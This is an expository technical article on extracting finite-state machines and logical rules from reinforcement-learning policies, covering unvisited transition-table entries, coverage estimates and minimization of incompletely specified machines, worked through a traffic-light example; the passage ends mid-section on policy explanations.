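# Unvisited states and don't-care entries in models extracted from learned policies

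## What an extracted model is and why it has blank entries

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the policy is usually a neural network, and inspecting its weights reveals little about what the agent will do. Researchers therefore often record runs of the policy in its environment, called rollouts, and build a small model that reproduces the recorded behavior. This small model, called an extracted model, can be a finite-state machine, another kind of automaton, or a set of rules.

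Extracted models can be very small. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, took a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from one step to the next) that played the Atari game Pong perfectly and reduced it to 3 memory states and 10 observations. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied the idea to agents that run on large language models and do work such as repairing software or serving customers. They obtained machines with 7 to 43 states from twelve public datasets of recorded runs.

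People usually want such a model to predict what the agent will do next time, perhaps in a new state. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants saw a summary of an agent's policy and had to predict the agent's actions in states that the summary did not show. Someone who makes such predictions from an extracted model may be relying on entries for states that no rollout reached.

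### The transition table

The model usually extracted from a policy with memory is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has one output, here an action. The machine has a finite set of states H, a start state, a finite set of observation symbols O, and a transition function Δ: H × O → H. At each step it receives an observation, moves to the state given by Δ, and outputs that state's action. The state is the machine's only memory, so if two histories lead to the same state, the machine responds identically to any later observations.

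A transition table lists Δ in full, with a row for each state, a column for each observation, and the next state in each cell. Koul and colleagues build theirs by running the network and recording, at each step, the old state, the observation, the new state and the action that followed. If the data contain p distinct states and q distinct observations, the table has p × q cells. The rollouts fill only the cells whose state and observation occurred together.

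By definition, Δ gives a next state for every pair, but the rollouts supply only a partial function, which has no value for some pairs. A cell that no rollout filled is a blank entry. A completion is any way of filling all the blank entries without changing the recorded ones. The result is a completely specified machine, which *Mining Precise Test Oracle Modelled by FSM* (2022) defines as one that has a transition for every pair of state and input.

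Blank entries can easily outnumber the filled ones. The machine that Cho and colleagues extracted for SWE-agent, a software-repairing agent, has 25 states and 24 symbols, so its table has 600 cells. They assume 51 transitions when calculating how much data the machine needs, which would fill about one cell in twelve. They leave the other cells blank on purpose and measure how far a new run can go before it needs a missing transition. Many other uses, such as simulating the agent or predicting its next action in every situation, require the blank cells to be filled.

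### A traffic-light example

Suppose an agent drives a vehicle and has two actions, go and stop. At each step it observes a clear road, a red light, a city sign or a depot sign. Its rollouts produce this table.

| State | Action | Clear | Red | City sign | Depot sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (start) | go | S0 | blank | S1 | S2 |
| S1 | go | S1 | S3 | blank | blank |
| S2 | go | S2 | S2 | blank | blank |
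| S3 | stop | S1 | S3 | blank | blank |

The agent starts in S0 and drives until it passes a sign. After a city sign it is in S1, where a red light takes it to S3 and it stops. When the road clears, it returns to S1 and drives on. After a depot sign it is in S2, where it drives through red lights.

Nine of the 16 cells are filled and seven are blank. Each blank can hold any of the four states, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 ways to complete the table without adding states, and all of them reproduce every rollout exactly.

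What does the agent do at a red light before it has seen any sign? The cell for S0 and red is blank, and its four possible contents describe four different drivers:

- With S3 in the cell, the agent stops, and afterwards behaves as it does in the city.
- With S1, it drives through this light and stops at the next one.
- With S2, it drives through this light and through later ones too, as it does at the depot.
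- With S0, it drives through and carries on as if it had seen nothing, so a later city sign would still make it start stopping.

Each of these contents appears in 4,096 of the completions, so the agent stops in a quarter of them and goes in the rest. That ratio arises because three of the four states have the action "go", so it does not estimate what the real agent would do.

### How cells come to be blank

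Some entries are blank because the environment cannot produce the situation. If every route in the example has exactly one sign, a second sign never appears, so the six blanks in the two sign columns result from the layout of the roads. Engineers encountered such blanks long before anyone extracted models from neural networks. *Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962), a Bell Labs paper, covers circuits whose tables have blanks only because the inputs cannot change in certain ways.

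Other entries are blank because the situation can arise but did not during the recording. In the example, a red light could stand before the first sign, but none of the rollouts included one. Rarer situations are more likely to be missed. For the SWE-agent machine, Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 independent runs are enough to see all 51 transitions with 95 percent probability, provided that each transition occurs in at least 1 percent of runs. But a transition that occurs in only one run in 10,000 would have about a 93 percent chance of still being missing after 693 runs.

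Grouping states and observations can also create a blank or hide one. A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, and its observations may be images, so building a table requires sorting both into a finite number of classes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions grouping states into abstract states to make a policy summary comprehensible to its user. But one visit fills a cell for every combination of state and observation grouped into it. Suppose the "red" column covers both steady and flashing red lights, and the rollouts contained only steady ones. The cell for S1 and red is then filled, although no rollout shows the agent meeting a flashing red light in the city.

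Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept this loss in *ATLAS*. They study an agent that tries to break into test computers. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and the computers' replies into broad categories, and an algorithm then learns a model from 20 runs on each computer. A transition in that model shows that the agent went from one category of step to another, but not which commands in a category it tried. The researchers keep a list of the frequent commands in each category, so a reader can check some of the detail that the grouping hides.

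Finer grouping leaves more entries blank because it spreads the same experience over more cells. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) extracted machines at two settings for Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The coarser setting gave 12 states and 38 observations, or 456 cells, and the finer one gave 42 states and 200 observations, or 8,400 cells. Both machines had the same average score. Some of the blanks in the larger table would therefore not appear in the smaller one, though the agent's behavior gives no reason to prefer either table.

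Later processing can also empty a filled cell. To remove one-off digressions, Cho and colleagues delete any transition that occurred exactly once in the data, unless it is the only one leaving its state. A blank in their machines may therefore stand for a step the agent did take.

### Don't-care and don't-know

A don't-care is a blank entry whose content cannot matter, because the situation cannot arise or its outcome is irrelevant. A don't-know is a blank entry for a situation that can arise but does not appear in any rollout. The two look the same in a table built from rollouts.

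The first notion is common in circuit design, where blank entries are an old subject. *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, another Bell Labs paper, has a section on them. The University of Washington lecture slide *Incompletely specified functions* uses the standard example of a circuit that adds 1 to a decimal digit. The circuit receives the digit as four bits, which allow 16 patterns. The digits 0 to 9 use only ten of these, 0000 to 1001, and the other six should never occur. The circuit also has four output bits, so those six patterns leave 24 output bits unspecified. More than 16 million different functions would therefore be correct, and the designer can choose whichever is cheapest to build.

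The designer can justifiably do this because the rest of the device guarantees that the six patterns never occur, and because the designer decides what the circuit does, so there is no existing behavior to misdescribe. The guarantee can fail even in hardware, since electrical noise or a bad power-up can put a circuit with memory into a supposedly impossible state and leave it stuck there. Careful designers add a way to detect such states or get out of them.

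Someone predicting an agent's behavior starts with neither the freedom to fill a blank entry as they like nor a guarantee that the situation it covers never occurs. The policy already exists, and its neural network produces some action for any observation it receives, so the entry has a correct value and a guess can be wrong. Rollouts cannot supply the guarantee, because they record only what happened, and no number of them can show that something else is impossible. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit by citing E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that examples of what a system does, without examples of what it never does, are not enough in general to identify the automaton that produced them. Calling a blank a don't-care requires knowledge from outside the rollouts, such as a map of the roads or the rules of a game.

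Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of blank entry in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*. They learn small controllers from tables that list an action for each sequence of observations. The symbol † marks sequences that can never occur. The symbol χ marks sequences that can occur but for which the table gives no action, for instance because the program that computed the strategy stopped searching at a certain depth. In their example, a robot has to reach one cell of a small grid. Every run starts with the same observation, so any sequence that starts with a different one is a don't-care. The robot's actions after it reaches its goal are also don't-cares, because they no longer matter.

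Their procedure treats any sequence absent from the table as a don't-care. This is reasonable when the table comes from a mathematical description of the environment, because a program can work out from that description what is possible. If the table came from rollouts, the same convention would treat every unknown entry as a don't-care.

The vocabulary of automata learning makes that mistake easy. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) uses one square symbol for "don't care", "don't know" and "maybe". The task is to find a smallest automaton that accepts every word in one set and rejects every word in another, and it may accept or reject any other word. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026), "don't know" means that some acceptable solutions accept a word and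 others reject it. One symbol is enough for these problems because several automata would be correct and the learner needs only one of them. *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures* (2023) is closer to the position of someone studying an agent, because it uses a question mark for a transition that the hidden machine has but the learner has not yet discovered.

Whether a blank is a don't-care also depends on where the agent will operate. The six blanks in the sign columns of the traffic-light table look harmless as long as every route has exactly one sign. If the vehicle moves to a town where a route can have two signs, those blanks become don't-knows, even though the agent and the table have not changed.

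The blank for a red light in S0 is a don't-know from the start, and guessing its value can make other blanks matter. Suppose an analyst fills it with S3, perhaps because stopping seems cautious. After a red light, the machine is then in S3, or in S1 once the road clears, and it still has not passed a sign. When the route's only sign appears, the machine needs an entry from one of the columns that looked harmless, and that entry is also blank.

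## Building the transition table and measuring how much of it is filled

The number of entries an analyst has to guess depends on how they build the table. For policies with memory, analysts usually start with the 2018 method of Koul and colleagues, and later work reuses parts of it. Most of the method's steps help sort the network's continuous memory and observations into a finite number of classes.

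### From a recurrent network to a table

At each step the network converts its observation, such as a video frame, into a short list of features. It combines these with its old memory to produce a new memory, which it uses to choose an action. Koul and colleagues turn the features and the memory into discrete symbols with two autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. Each autoencoder here computes b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))), where the encoder E compresses the input x, the quantize step rounds each bottleneck unit to −1, 0 or +1, and the decoder D reconstructs the input. Because each unit can take only three values, the bottleneck always holds one of a finite number of codes.

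The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and collect its memory vectors and feature vectors.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the feature vectors.
3. Insert both into the network, so that every memory and feature vector passes through its autoencoder before the network uses it.
4. If the altered network plays worse than the original, fine-tune it on the original's rollouts until its action probabilities match.
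5. Run the altered network and log the old memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at every step.
6. Give each distinct memory code a row and each distinct feature code a column, and enter the logged transitions.

The table therefore describes the altered network, which may differ from the original policy. In Pong, the altered network scored 20 at first and 21 after fine-tuning, which matched the original's score. In Breakout, the original scored 773 and the best altered network scored 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the altered network failed to press it. Koul and colleagues attribute the loss to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. So a filled cell can also be wrong about the original policy, most likely where the training data were sparse.

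Older methods group a trained network's memory vectors without changing the network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) surveys such methods for networks that recognize formal languages. They fill the table by feeding the network symbols, either at random or breadth-first (trying every continuation up to some depth). A breadth-first search can fill whole rows because a language network can be fed any symbol at any time, whereas a policy in its environment receives only the observations that the environment produces.

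Grouping afterwards can also cause conflicts, because two memory vectors in the same group may move to different groups on the same symbol. The common remedy is to keep the most frequent transition and discard the others. The altered network of Koul and colleagues cannot have such conflicts, because it computes each new code from only the old code and the feature code. If its codes are too coarse, the network's behavior changes instead.

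More recent methods can skip the explicit table. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) sample runs from a recurrent policy and fit a finite-state controller to them, either with an automaton-learning algorithm or by training a second, simpler network. By definition, their controller has an action rule and a memory update for every pair of memory state and observation. Someone who has only the finished controller cannot tell which of those entries were based on data.

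### What noisy rollouts add

For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues trained the autoencoders on noisy rollouts. The policy played normally for a random number of steps, then took a random action with probability 0.3 at each later step. Some random actions match the policy's own choice, so in Pong, which has three actions, a uniform draw would change the action on about 20 percent of these later steps. The random actions lead to positions that the policy would not reach by itself, and the researchers found that this variety made the autoencoders more robust.

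The noise improved the codes but did not fill the table, because the logged transitions came from later runs of the finished network. An analyst could also log noisy runs. The network updates its memory from its old memory and the current observation, regardless of any forced action, so the logged next state would be its real response to an unusual situation. In the traffic-light example, a vehicle that randomly waits on a clear road before its first sign might still be there when a light turns red, which would fill the blank for S0 and red.

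However, random noise rarely takes the agent far from the policy's usual path. With three actions and noise of 0.3, each action that the policy would not choose has a 0.1 chance of being taken at each step. If reaching a situation requires ten such actions in a row, the chance of reaching it from any given starting point is one in ten billion.

### How empty the table is

In one of their Pong experiments, Koul and colleagues obtained 380 states and 374 observations, so the table has 142,120 cells. They do not report how many were filled, but it was probably only a small fraction. They used a deterministic version of the game, in which the same actions from the same start always produce the same frames. A policy that always takes its most probable action therefore repeats the same run every time, and each state tends to occur with only one observation. Danesh and colleagues found a similar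 pattern in their own Pong machines. In one machine with 383 states, the next state never depended on the observation. In another with 384 states, it depended on the observation in only two states.

If each of the 380 states has one filled cell, then 380 of the table's 142,120 cells are filled, or about 0.3 percent. Even ten filled cells per state would leave more than 97 percent of the table blank. Koul and colleagues then shrank their Pong tables to three or four states and concluded that the policy did not need its memory.

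If each state has one filled cell, the filled share of the table is one divided by the number of observations, so it falls as the number of observations grows. The largest table in the same study, for the game Boxing, has 2,621 states and 2,605 observations, or about 6.8 million cells. One filled cell per state would be about 0.04 percent of them.

Randomness in the game can pair a state with more than one observation, but it also brings in new states. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the runs overlapped a little but mostly visited states that other runs had not. More data can therefore lower the filled share. If further runs added 100 states and 100 observations to the Pong table, again with one filled cell per state, the table would grow to 227,520 cells and the filled share would drop from 0.27 to 0.21 percent.

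A new run can also reach a code that has no row or column. A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units, the smaller size used for Atari memory, allows about 3.4 × 10³⁰ codes, but the Pong table lists 380 of them. Any measure of coverage should count a missing row or column as a blank.

The same problem occurs in current work on robots. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn automata from recorded demonstrations and note that many combinations of history and input never occur in the data. They build transitions only from the recorded cases and list the inputs each state is known to accept, so a user can check whether a prediction rests on a recorded case.

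### Estimating the chance of meeting a blank

The filled share counts every cell equally, although an agent may spend nearly all its time in a few of them. To estimate how often the agent will reach an unfilled cell in its next run, an analyst needs the number of visits to each cell, and preferably also the number of separate rollouts in which the cell occurred.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which is also credited to Alan Turing, uses the cells that occurred exactly once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, give the formula as

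chance of an unseen cell ≈ (number of cells seen exactly once) / (number of steps).

We can estimate how often a new step will land in a blank cell by leaving out one recorded step at a time. If the omitted step was the only visit to its cell, that cell would be blank without it. The share of such steps is the estimate. If 40 cells were visited exactly once in 10,000 steps, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. A table can therefore be more than 99 percent blank even though the agent, in its usual circumstances, rarely reaches a blank cell.

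Ecologists use this estimate for the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing, to estimate the chance that the next test reveals new behavior. One test can exercise many parts of a program, just as one rollout can fill many cells, and *STADS* includes a separate statistical model for that case. For rollouts, the leave-one-out reasoning gives a simpler estimate, which is the fraction of rollouts that contain at least one cell found in no other rollout. If 9 of 200 rollouts do, the chance that the next rollout fills a blank cell is about 4.5 percent.

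If none of n new rollouts needs an entry missing from the finished table, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate π of rollouts that do. The rollouts used to build the table cannot be counted, because every entry they need is already in it. If the new rollouts are independent, the chance that none of them needs a missing entry is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, sets this chance equal to 0.05 and obtains the 95 percent upper limit 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n. So if 300 new rollouts need no missing entries, the rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

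The rule also works for subgroups, such as the patients of a particular age or sex mentioned in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. If only 60 of the 300 rollouts took place at night, the limit for night driving is 3/60, or 5 percent.

### Steps that depend on each other

Both calculations assume independent observations, but the steps of a rollout are not independent. Suppose the vehicle stops at only one red light in all its rollouts and waits there for 50 steps. The cell for S3 and red then has 49 visits and looks well established, although they all come from one stop. Because the cell does not count as seen once, the Good–Turing estimate is too low.

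Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can be. They consider a process that usually stays where it is and, with a small probability p, jumps to an item picked at random from a very large set. With a million items, p = 1 percent and 10,000 steps, the process visits only about 100 items. A fresh random draw from the set would then be an unvisited item about 99.99 percent of the time, but the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1 percent on average. The error remains in longer recordings if the set of items is larger still.

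Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Danesh and colleagues found that in one MsPacman machine, the run took most branches only once. That run contains many cells seen once, so Good–Turing predicts many new cells. But the game is deterministic, so the next run from the same start would repeat the first and visit no new cells.

As a correction, Pananjady and colleagues propose leaving out a window of steps around each step, instead of only the step itself, and checking whether the same cell occurs anywhere else. The window has to be longer than the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its earlier state. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the method to cells seen exactly once, twice and so on, so an analyst can estimate how much of the agent's time goes to cells visited only once or twice.

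These methods assume a process that settles into a stable long-run pattern. Many rollouts are short, with a definite beginning and end, so it is simpler to count whole rollouts with independently drawn starting conditions. The choice of unit greatly changes the limit given by the rule of three. If each of the 300 clean rollouts lasted 1,000 steps, treating the steps as independent would give an unjustified limit of 0.001 percent per step. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, the 300 rollouts count as only one, and the exact formula with n = 1 gives a limit of 95 percent.

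Some departures from independence harm the estimates less. Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a program that searches for software faults and picks new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed. Over 8.2 months of total running time on six programs, the errors shrank as the number of tests grew. The estimates might therefore also work for rollouts that an analyst steers toward unfamiliar cases, but the result may not carry over to agents.

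### When the situations change

These figures apply only to the conditions of the rollouts. Suppose 300 new rollouts on one-sign routes meet no blank, and the vehicle then moves to a town where 40 percent of routes have two signs. Every route with a second sign leads to a blank in the traffic-light table, so at least 40 percent of rollouts there will meet a blank. The limit of 1 percent was correct only for the one-sign routes.

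A limit can be adjusted for a mild change if the analyst knows how mild it is. If no kind of rollout becomes more than five times as common as before, a rate below 1 percent stays below 5 percent. But the analyst cannot learn that factor from rollouts, and no such factor exists when a situation that never occurred before starts to occur. Noisy rollouts also involve a change of this kind. A coverage figure calculated from them applies to the agent with its random actions, and the agent will visit the cells at different rates without those actions.

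### How finely to group the states

An analyst can always raise the filled share by grouping more coarsely. In the traffic-light table, 9 of 16 cells (56 percent) are filled. Suppose the analyst puts the city sign and the depot sign in one class, "sign", and merges the two states that follow them, S1 and S2, into one state, M.

| State | Clear | Red | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | S0 | blank | M |
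| M | M | S3 or M | blank |
| S3 | M | S3 | blank |

Now 6 of 9 cells are filled, or 67 percent, but the table has lost the important distinction between the city, where the agent stops at red lights, and the depot, where it drives on. The cell for M and red therefore has two recorded transitions. If most of the recorded red lights were in the city, keeping the most frequent transition produces a machine that stops at every red light after a sign, and the finished table doesn't show that some rollouts contradicted it. An analyst who groups states afterwards should therefore also report how many visits agreed with each cell's entry.

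Koul and colleagues found wrong merges in tests where they knew the right answer. One network had learned to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, a task that needs four states. With 16 units in the memory bottleneck, the table had 316 states, classified every test string correctly and reduced to the right four-state machine. With 8 units, it had 192 states, classified only 96 percent of strings correctly and still had 115 states after reduction. The coarser codes had merged memories that the network needed to keep apart, and the extra states in the final machine represent the resulting errors.

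Researchers usually choose the code size or similarity threshold by performance. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) reuses the method of Koul and colleagues and treats code size as a trade-off between a simpler machine and better performance. Pan and colleagues group histories whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and their robots succeeded most often at an intermediate threshold.

Performance is a reasonable guide to merges that matter often, but a poor guide to the rest. Danesh and colleagues' two Acrobot machines had the same average score, although one table was about 18 times as large as the other. We cannot tell from the score whether the smaller table merged observations to which the policy would respond differently in some rare position, or whether the larger one split observations that the policy treats alike.

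## Minimizing a model that has blank entries

An extracted table with hundreds of states is too large to read, so analysts usually merge states before they interpret it. They look for a minimal machine, which reproduces every recorded entry with the fewest possible states. If the table has blanks, merging also fills some of them, and several minimal machines with different predictions can fit the same rollouts.

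The standard method comes from circuit design. Paull and Unger (1959), in *Minimizing the Number of States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Switching Functions*, warned that simple extensions of the methods for full tables do not solve the problem in general when a circuit's table has unspecified entries. They applied their own procedure to about two dozen tables of up to about 15 rows, and none took more than two hours. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, automated most of the steps in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*.

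### Which states can merge

Two states are compatible if merging them contradicts no recorded entry. Comparing their actions is not enough to decide this, because one merger can force another. In the traffic-light table, a red light takes S1 to S3 but leaves S2 in S2. A machine that treats S1 and S2 as one state has room for only one next state on red, so it must treat S3 and S2 as one state too. The method of Paull and Unger follows up these consequences for every pair:

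1. Mark each pair of states whose actions conflict.
2. For every other pair, list the pairs of next states that would also have to merge. Skip any observation for which either cell is blank.
3. Mark a pair if its list contains a marked pair. Repeat until a full pass adds no new marks. The unmarked pairs are compatible.

The traffic-light table has six pairs.

| Pair | Actions | Other pairs that must merge | Result |
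|---|---|---|---|
| S0, S1 | go, go | none | compatible |
| S0, S2 | go, go | none | compatible |
| S0, S3 | go, stop | not needed | conflict |
| S1, S2 | go, go | S2 and S3, on red | conflict |
| S1, S3 | go, stop | not needed | conflict |
| S2, S3 | go, stop | not needed | conflict |

S1 and S2 pass step 1 because both have the action "go". They fail step 3 because merging them would also require merging S2, which goes at a red light, with S3, which stops.

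S0 and S1 are compatible largely because the rollouts contain little data about them. S0 has no entry for a red light, and S1 has none for either sign, so the method can compare them only on a clear road. If two states have no filled column in common, only a difference in their actions can prevent a merger. A sparser table therefore tends to allow more mergers, and its minimal machine can be small because data are missing.

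### Choosing the merged states

The next step is to build larger sets of states. A set is compatible if every pair of states in it is compatible, and it is maximal if adding any other state would make it incompatible. The traffic-light table has three maximal compatible sets: {S0, S1}, {S0, S2} and {S3}.

To build a machine, the analyst chooses some compatible sets and turns each into a single state. The chosen sets must cover the table, so that every original state is in at least one set. They must also be closed, which means that for each set and each observation, the recorded next states all lie in one of the chosen sets. Without closure, a merged state would need two different next states for the same observation.

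Ebersole and Lecoq give an example in which closure fails. A table with six states has the maximal compatible sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {3, 6}, {5, 6} and {2, 5}. Only one pair of these sets, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, covers all six states. That pair is not closed, because one input takes members of {1, 2, 3, 4} to states 3 and 6, and neither set in the pair contains both. The machine therefore needs at least three states.

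The solution is to split {1, 2, 3, 4} into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which together with {5, 6} form a closed cover. One closure check involves a blank, because on some input one of states 3 and 4 leads to state 6 and the other has no entry. Ebersole and Lecoq fill the blank with 5, so the two next states are 5 and 6, which are in the same set. They comment that blanks "may be given a value of any state desired", and that other three-state machines are possible.

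A search that considers only maximal sets would miss this solution. Grasselli and Luccio (1965), in *A Method for Minimizing the Number of Internal States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Networks*, identified the smaller sets that the search must include. They call a compatible set prime if every larger compatible set that contains it requires some additional merger. The set {1, 2} can be useful even though it is smaller than {1, 2, 3, 4}, because it doesn't require merging 3 and 6. Prime sets alone are always enough to build a smallest machine, although finding one can take very long for a large table. Ebersole and Lecoq left the choice of sets to the user, because programming the method of Grasselli and Luccio would have doubled the length of their program.

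*Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* proves that maximal sets alone are enough for relay-type circuits whose blanks all come from limits on how the inputs can change. Blanks that result from missing data may not follow this pattern.

The traffic-light table is also easy to minimize. S1, S2 and S3 conflict with each other, so no two can share a state, and any machine that fits the table needs at least three states. The three maximal sets form a closed cover, so three states are enough.

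### Opposite findings from the same rollouts

S0 can merge with either S1 or S2. If the analyst merges it with S1, the resulting machine treats a road without signs like the city.

| City-default machine | Action | Clear | Red | City sign | Depot sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = {S0, S1} (start) | go | A | C | A | B |
| B = {S2} | go | B | B | blank | blank |
| C = {S3} | stop | A | C | blank | blank |

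If the analyst merges S0 with S2, the machine treats a road without signs like the depot.

| Depot-default machine | Action | Clear | Red | City sign | Depot sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = {S1} | go | A | C | blank | blank |
| B = {S0, S2} (start) | go | B | B | A | B |
| C = {S3} | stop | A | C | blank | blank |

At a red light before any sign, the city-default machine stops and the depot-default machine drives on. In the city-default machine, a city sign changes nothing, so a reader could conclude that the agent ignores city signs and reacts only to depot signs. A reader of the depot-default machine could conclude the reverse, and the rollouts give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

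An analyst could also keep all three maximal sets whole, which puts S0 in two merged states. The start state could then be either {S0, S1} or {S0, S2}, and that choice alone determines whether the machine stops at the first red light.

Minimization preserves the machine's actions on every sequence of observations that, from the start state, uses only filled cells in the original table. At each step of such a sequence, the minimized machine is in a merged state that contains the original machine's state, and all members of a merged state have the same action. These sequences include every rollout, and also sequences that join parts of different rollouts, because the original table already joins those parts. Both machines above therefore match the rollouts perfectly, so we can't tell which is right from any score calculated on those rollouts.

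The original table doesn't define what happens on a sequence that needs a blank cell, so minimization has no behavior to preserve there. The merger that creates the city-default machine fills three blanks by copying the entry for a red light from S1 to S0 and the entries for the two signs from S0 to S1. As a result, a depot sign after a city sign switches the vehicle to driving through red lights, although no rollout contains two signs. The filled share of the table also rises to 8 of 12 cells without any new data, as it does with coarser grouping.

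Each machine still has four blanks, and any of three states can fill each blank, so there are 81 ways to complete each machine and 162 minimal machines in total. Half of them stop at a red light before any sign, compared with a quarter of the original table's completions, although the rollouts are the same.

Minimization also excludes one possible driver, the one that drives through the first red light and stops at the next, because a machine needs a fourth state to represent that driver together with the recorded behavior. The need for an extra state doesn't establish whether a smaller machine is a better guess.

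An analyst can show these additions by noting which original states supplied each merged entry. In the first row of the city-default machine, S0 and S1 both supplied the entry for a clear road, only S1 supplied the one for a red light, and only S0 supplied those for the signs. The analyst should also break down visit counts by original state. If the rollouts visit the cell for S1 and red 40 times, the merged cell for A and red shows 40 visits, even though none of them took place before a sign.

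### Why a full table has only one minimal machine

In a table without blanks, two states are equivalent if every sequence of observations leads to the same actions from both. Equivalence is transitive (if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z), so the states fall into separate groups. After removing any states that the machine cannot reach, the analyst merges each group into one state. The resulting minimal machine is unique except for the names of its states.

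Compatibility is not transitive. S0 is compatible with both S1 and S2, but S1 conflicts with S2. S0 can join either because the entry that would distinguish it from one of them is blank.

If an analyst fills in the blanks before minimizing, the result is unique, but it depends on how the blanks were filled. Suppose the analyst enters S3 as the next state for S0 on red, and decides that S1 responds to the two signs as S0 does. S0 and S1 are then equivalent, and the machine shrinks to three states. If the analyst decides instead that a depot sign after a city sign leaves the agent in S1, S0 and S1 differ and all four states remain. Minimizing with the blanks still in place selects the completions that let the most states merge.

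### Minimizing logical rules

Rules have the same problem. Suppose the analyst describes the vehicle by whether it has passed a city sign, whether it has passed a depot sign, and whether it faces a red light. These three yes-or-no features have eight combinations. The rollouts contain five of them, and the vehicle stopped in only one.

| City sign | Depot sign | Red light | Recorded action | Rule 1: stop if city sign and red | Rule 2: stop if red and no depot sign |
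|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | go | go | go |
| no | no | yes | none | go | stop |
| no | yes | no | go | go | go |
| no | yes | yes | go | go | go |
| yes | no | no | go | go | go |
| yes | no | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | no | none | go | go |
| yes | yes | yes | none | stop | go |

The two rules are equally short and fit all five recorded cases, but they give different predictions for two of the three unvisited ones. They give the same prediction for the third, a clear road after both signs, but no rollout supports that prediction either.

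The usual way to find such rules is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, named after the philosopher Willard Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey. McCluskey's *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956) deals with switching circuits, such as those in computers and telephone exchanges. To find a rule for stopping, we can write each combination as three digits, in the order of the table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

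1. List the combinations in which the rule must apply, here only 101, and the free ones, in which it may or may not apply: 001, 110 and 111.
2. Combine any two entries that differ in a single digit, and replace that digit with a dash. This gives –01, 1–1 and 11–.
3. Keep combining the results until no two can be combined. The patterns left are called prime implicants. Here the algorithm stops after one round.
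4. Choose the fewest patterns that cover every combination in which the rule must apply. Either –01 or 1–1 covers 101.

The pattern –01 means "red and no depot sign", and 1–1 means "city sign and red". The free combinations help to shorten the patterns in steps 2 and 3, but no pattern has to cover them in step 4, so the algorithm uses them only where they make the rule shorter. For larger problems, the tutorial *Quine McCluskey Algorithm* saves time by grouping the entries by their number of ones and comparing only neighboring groups.

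The lists an analyst gives to minimization software can determine whether it treats unvisited cases as don't-cares. Dick (2008), in *Quine-McCluskey two-level logic minimization method*, provides a Python module that accepts lists of ones, zeros and don't-cares. As *Minimizing boolean expressions* explains, the user can supply any two lists and the module works out the third. If the analyst supplies the "stop" and "go" cases, the three unvisited combinations become don't-cares. If the analyst supplies the "stop" case and an empty list of don't-cares, the unvisited combinations count as "go", and the rule becomes "city sign, red and no depot sign".

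Separate rules for going and stopping can also contradict each other. One of the shortest rules for going is "clear road or depot sign". Suppose the analyst pairs it with the rule "stop if city sign and red". Each rule is correct for all five recorded cases, but neither applies at a red light before any sign. At a red light after both signs, both apply, so the vehicle should both stop and go.

### Rules offered as explanations of a policy

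In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) used this kind of minimization to answer people's questions about a robot's behavior. Their method finds a minimal logical expression for the states that match the question, then turns that expression into a sentence using templates. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended the method to teams of agents and compared their version with a direct adaptation of the original.

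The example has one drone and two ground robots on a search-and-rescue task. Each robot has six yes-or-no features, such as whether it detects the victim, so the team has 18 features and 262,144 possible combinations. The sampled runs used to build the model reached 63 of these combinations. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the adapted method sorts the recorded states by whether the drone can attempt a rescue under the policy. It then gives the states to the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, marking those where the drone can attempt a rescue as ones and those where it does not as zeros.

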